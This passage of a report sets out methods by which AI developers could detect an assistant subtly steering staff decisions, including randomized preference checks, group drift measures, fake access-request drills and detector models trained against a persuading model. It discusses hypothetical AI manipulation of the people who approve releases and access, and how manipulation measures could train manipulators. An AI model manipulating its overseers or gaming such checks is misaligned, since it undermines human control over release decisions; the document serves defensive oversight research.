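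It is more worrying if people move as far towards bad advice as towards good advice. A developer can check this by including some advice it knows to be wrong. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used six cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the AI's advice was poor in three. When the AI only listed treatments to consider or avoid, the size of participants' shifts did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, although six cases is a small number.

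In the same experiment, counting only how often people picked the treatment plans the AI recommended would have missed most of the AI's influence. When the AI wrongly warned against a good plan, the share of participants' choices that went to such plans fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent.

This design can detect the effect of one piece of advice, but it misses whatever shaped the first answer. If the researcher bases both answers on a summary that omits three failures, she may not change her answer and would get a weight of zero. Writing down an answer takes a minute if she already has a view, and far longer if she has to read thousands of lines of logs to form one.

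Detecting a change in one person also takes many questions. If the weight typically varies by 0.4 from question to question, a developer would need about 63 questions in each of two months to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in its average from 0.4 to 0.6.

People's use of advice can shift even within a session. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that, on questions experts had first answered wrongly, their acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 56.7 to 41.4 per cent when it always gave advice, and rose from 60.6 to 67.2 per cent when it had sometimes declined to. The fall could be chance (p = 0.082), but the final gap between the groups is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.013). A score from one session is therefore a poor guide to how someone usually behaves.

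### The same question with and without AI

A developer can also give the same question to two groups of colleagues and let only one group use the AI. Suppose the question is whether the 400 test runs justify releasing the model. People working from the raw logs without the AI have to decide for themselves what to do with the crashed runs, and some will keep them and arrive at 3 per cent. This comparison can reveal a misleading default or an omission that a before-and-after record would miss. The Transmitter describes a similar comparison in mammography, in which the most skilled readers did worse with computer help.

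A test that switches the assistant off for a day reveals little about which individuals the model has influenced, and it can't detect some effects of long contact. A researcher who has learned from the model that odd results usually mean a software bug will still believe this while the assistant is off.

To make the two groups alike, researchers have to assign people at random, but fewer people may now agree to work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers by about 20 per cent in early 2025. It started a larger experiment that August but later judged the results unreliable, mainly because many more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. If the people who depend most on AI are the ones who refuse, a similar study of AI's influence would probably underestimate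 it.

An employer could insist, but it would need a lot of staff. If 50 per cent of people working without AI would approve a release and 80 per cent of those working with it would, the developer needs about 39 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, it needs nearly 390 in each group. Few safety teams could spare even the 78 people needed in the first case to repeat one analysis.

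A developer doesn't need statistics to benefit from a disagreement, though. If a colleague independently analyses the logs and gets 3 per cent where the team got 1.3, that is reason enough to look at the crashed runs before releasing anything.

### Harmless preferences set at random

Developers could use the Anthropic trial's method as a routine check. They would flip a coin to set the assistant's preference in each of many small choices, then count how often the researcher agreed with the assistant. This works even for questions that have no right answer.

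Suppose she agrees with the assistant in 17 of 20 decisions, against the 10 expected by chance. The probability of at least 17 matches without any influence is

(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.1 per cent. The four numbers in the brackets are the ways of getting exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 matches.

This is strong evidence that the assistant influences her, but not that she is unusually dependent on it. If everyone followed an assistant 86 per cent of the time, the average in the Anthropic trial, about 70 per cent of people would score 17 or more. To test for unusual dependence, a developer would have to compare her with her colleagues. Twenty decisions allow only a rough comparison, because her true rate of agreement could plausibly lie anywhere from 62 to 97 per cent.

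The table shows how many decisions a developer needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting influence on one person, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The middle column shows how much more likely the person is to choose an option when the assistant favours it than when the assistant favours the alternative.

| How often the person follows the assistant | Influence in percentage points | Decisions needed |
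| --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 10 | about 620 |
| 60% | 20 | about 150 |
| 75% | 50 | 23 |
| 86% | 72 | 11 |

A developer could detect weak influence across a team much more easily than in one person, since 25 people could supply 150 decisions by making six each. The developer would need about 95 decisions from one person in each of two periods to have the same chance of noticing that her agreement had risen from 70 to 85 per cent.

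At the Anthropic trial's pace of four decisions in about 65 minutes, 20 decisions would take each researcher nearly five and a half hours. The developer could save time by setting the preferences in each researcher's ordinary work, but they might cause harm there. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* shows that an assigned belief can change what a coding agent concludes. Using exercises or finished projects would be safer, as would running each affected analysis both ways before anyone relies on it.

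The check also can't detect the model's own bias on the choices it covers, because the coin decides those recommendations. It shows how readily someone follows advice now, but not where three months of advice have led her. Staff should know that such checks take place, and some will then examine the assistant's suggestions more carefully. That would lower their scores and improve their work, so a developer might reasonably welcome it.

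### Drift in a whole group

A developer could look for slow changes in heavy users of a model by comparing them with people who have had little contact with it. It would learn more from their decisions about fixed cases than from their general opinions. Every quarter, both groups could read the same 20 descriptions of imaginary models, each with test results and a request for access, and say which requests they would approve. If approvals rise from 30 to 50 per cent among heavy users and from 30 to 38 per cent in the other group, events that affected everyone can explain only 8 points of the heavy users' 20-point rise.

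The remaining 12 points might still reflect something the exposed group has correctly learned. To check this, the developer could plant a flaw in half the cases, such as a summary that gives results for only 37 of 40 tests. People who had learned more about models might approve more of the sound requests and still reject the flawed ones, while people who had become too trusting would approve more of both.

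With 25 people in each group, and individual changes that typically vary by 15 percentage points, a true 12-point gap between the groups would be statistically significant about 80 per cent of the time. Two rounds would require 2,000 judgements, or about 67 hours of staff time at two minutes each. One steered person would barely move the group average, and individual results would be too noisy to use because researchers are only moderately consistent when they rate the same idea more than once.

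The developer must also find a comparison group with little exposure to the model, which is difficult where most engineers use the newest one. Those who avoid it may have distrusted it from the start. Staff at another organisation could serve instead, but they might differ in other ways and may well use a similar model.

### Following advice and granting access

All four designs measure how susceptible people are to an assistant in general, or how much they depend on it. This is their main limit, because someone may follow an assistant's advice on statistical methods and still refuse a harmful request. In the Anthropic trial, the agent had much less influence on the final recommendation than on the choice of methods. A high score may only mean that a researcher sensibly delegates decisions she considers unimportant. A low score doesn't prove safety either, since a researcher who disputes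 the assistant's every calculation might still approve a plausible request when she is tired.

Drills would come closer to testing the real danger. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks, and an AI developer could have a trusted assistant request an account that company policy forbids. The account would not exist, so approving it would do no damage. Staff would come to expect frequent drills, but sending four a year to each of 100 people would give the developer 400 decisions. If staff approved 20 of the requests, the company would know that its approval process fails about one time in 20, whether or not manipulation was the cause.

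### What pairs, panels and rotation add

Forum proposals for psychological testing also include organisational measures, such as working in pairs, keeping sessions short, rotating staff and having a group review the AI's suggestions. These are mainly meant to prevent manipulation, but some would also help to detect it.

Working in pairs helps if the partners record their findings separately and someone investigates the differences. But the partners may agree only because they use the same model. Suppose each partner independently follows their assistant in 86 per cent of choices between two options. The partners will agree about 76 per cent of the time if both assistants favour the same option, which could look like independent confirmation. They will disagree just as often if the assistants favour opposite options, and the influence will be obvious. A developer could therefore learn much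 more from pairs by giving their assistants opposite preferences, or by having one partner work without AI. Obozrevatel mentions a similar concern about separate research teams whose models share the same preferences.

A review panel has the same weakness if its members use the same model. The panel also needs to record each member's view before the discussion, because a joint verdict doesn't show who disagreed and who gave in. Members with different outlooks are more likely to question a choice that the others take for granted.

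At each handover in a rotation, the departing researcher and her replacement could judge the same cases before the replacement has read any notes or talked with the model. A difference at one handover would prove little, because the two people also differ in experience, but a consistent pattern across many handovers would be worth investigating. Short sessions help very little with detection, except by providing convenient moments to write down a judgement.

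### Teaching people the signs of manipulation

Tom Davidson, who writes about AI risk, has proposed studying manipulation by having AI systems practise it. A developer would train one model to persuade people of both true and false claims, while a second model looked for the techniques the first one used. The second model would have to describe each technique clearly enough for a person to recognise it in a sample of text. The developer could then teach people the signs and train a narrow detection model to point them out. The persuading model would have to find new techniques to get past the detector, and the detector would then learn those too. The developer would put only the detector into normal use.

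One of Davidson's examples is a chatbot that nudges staff at AI companies into thinking current safety methods are good enough. He suggests testing whether training makes people less vulnerable, and the random-preference design would suit this well. A developer could train half its staff, chosen at random, and see whether they followed an assistant's arbitrary preferences less often than the other half.

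Some of the signs would be statistical. The detector might report that an argument with a certain structure is three times as likely to appear when a model is lying. If 1 per cent of the model's messages were lies, such a warning would raise the chance that a given message was a lie only to about 3 per cent, which would justify a closer look but not much more. The detector would not help with a false impression created entirely by omission, because the text might contain nothing suspicious. Davidson himself thinks the benefits could be small if the greatest dangers are too complicated or too specific to one situation.

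A commenter objected that the research would also give the techniques to people who should not have them, such as criminals, advertisers and autocrats. The commenter compared it to experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and wondered whether the researchers should record how easy the results were to obtain and then destroy them. Teaching staff to resist a technique without showing them how to use it may be impossible.

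### Cognitive security and its double use

In 2026 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued that AI safety needs a research field devoted to cognitive security, by which he means people's ability to keep control over their beliefs and actions. He wants better tests of how AI affects human psychology in the short and long term. Researchers could test many models cheaply on simulated people, and use large studies of real people to check the simulations' accuracy and measure the slower effects. He also calls for independent evaluations, more openness about what companies reward their models for, and clearer legal liability for harm.

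Steinhardt expects the work to have strong political support because child-safety campaigners already care about manipulation by chatbots. He credits these campaigners with the main role in blocking a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States. Tests developed to protect children could also help protect researchers, although measuring a tired engineer's misplaced trust in a log summary might require quite different methods from measuring a teenager's attachment to a chatbot.

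One reader questioned the definition, pointing out that mentors, friends and advertisers have always shaped people's beliefs, so nobody fully controls their own. A test that counted all influence as harm would flag good teaching. The before-and-after design has the same problem unless some of the advice is known to be wrong.

Other readers raised a more serious objection, that anyone with a good measure of manipulation could use it to train a manipulator. An accurate simulation of how people react to AI would provide unlimited scores to train on. One reader thought the hardest part would be designing a test good enough to detect dangerous effects but not good enough to train on. That reader suggested extensive surveys of users, linked to records of their AI use in a way that protects privacy.

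According to a reply in the same discussion, an unscrupulous company could already train its models on the reactions of its real users, so a simulation of short-term effects would help it little. Outside evaluators, who have few or no users, would gain much more because they could compare different companies' models under the same conditions. This answer is fairly good for large companies but weaker for smaller groups without users of their own, because they would gain access to the same simulation.

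The objection also applies to the four decision-based designs, though less strongly, because a few thousand staff decisions a year are far less useful for training than the reactions of millions of users. But those decisions would show which arguments work on the particular people who control a model's access and release. A developer would have to keep records of these decisions away from its models, as it would the results of psychological tests, and make sure that nobody used a researcher's agreement with her assistant as a reward in training.
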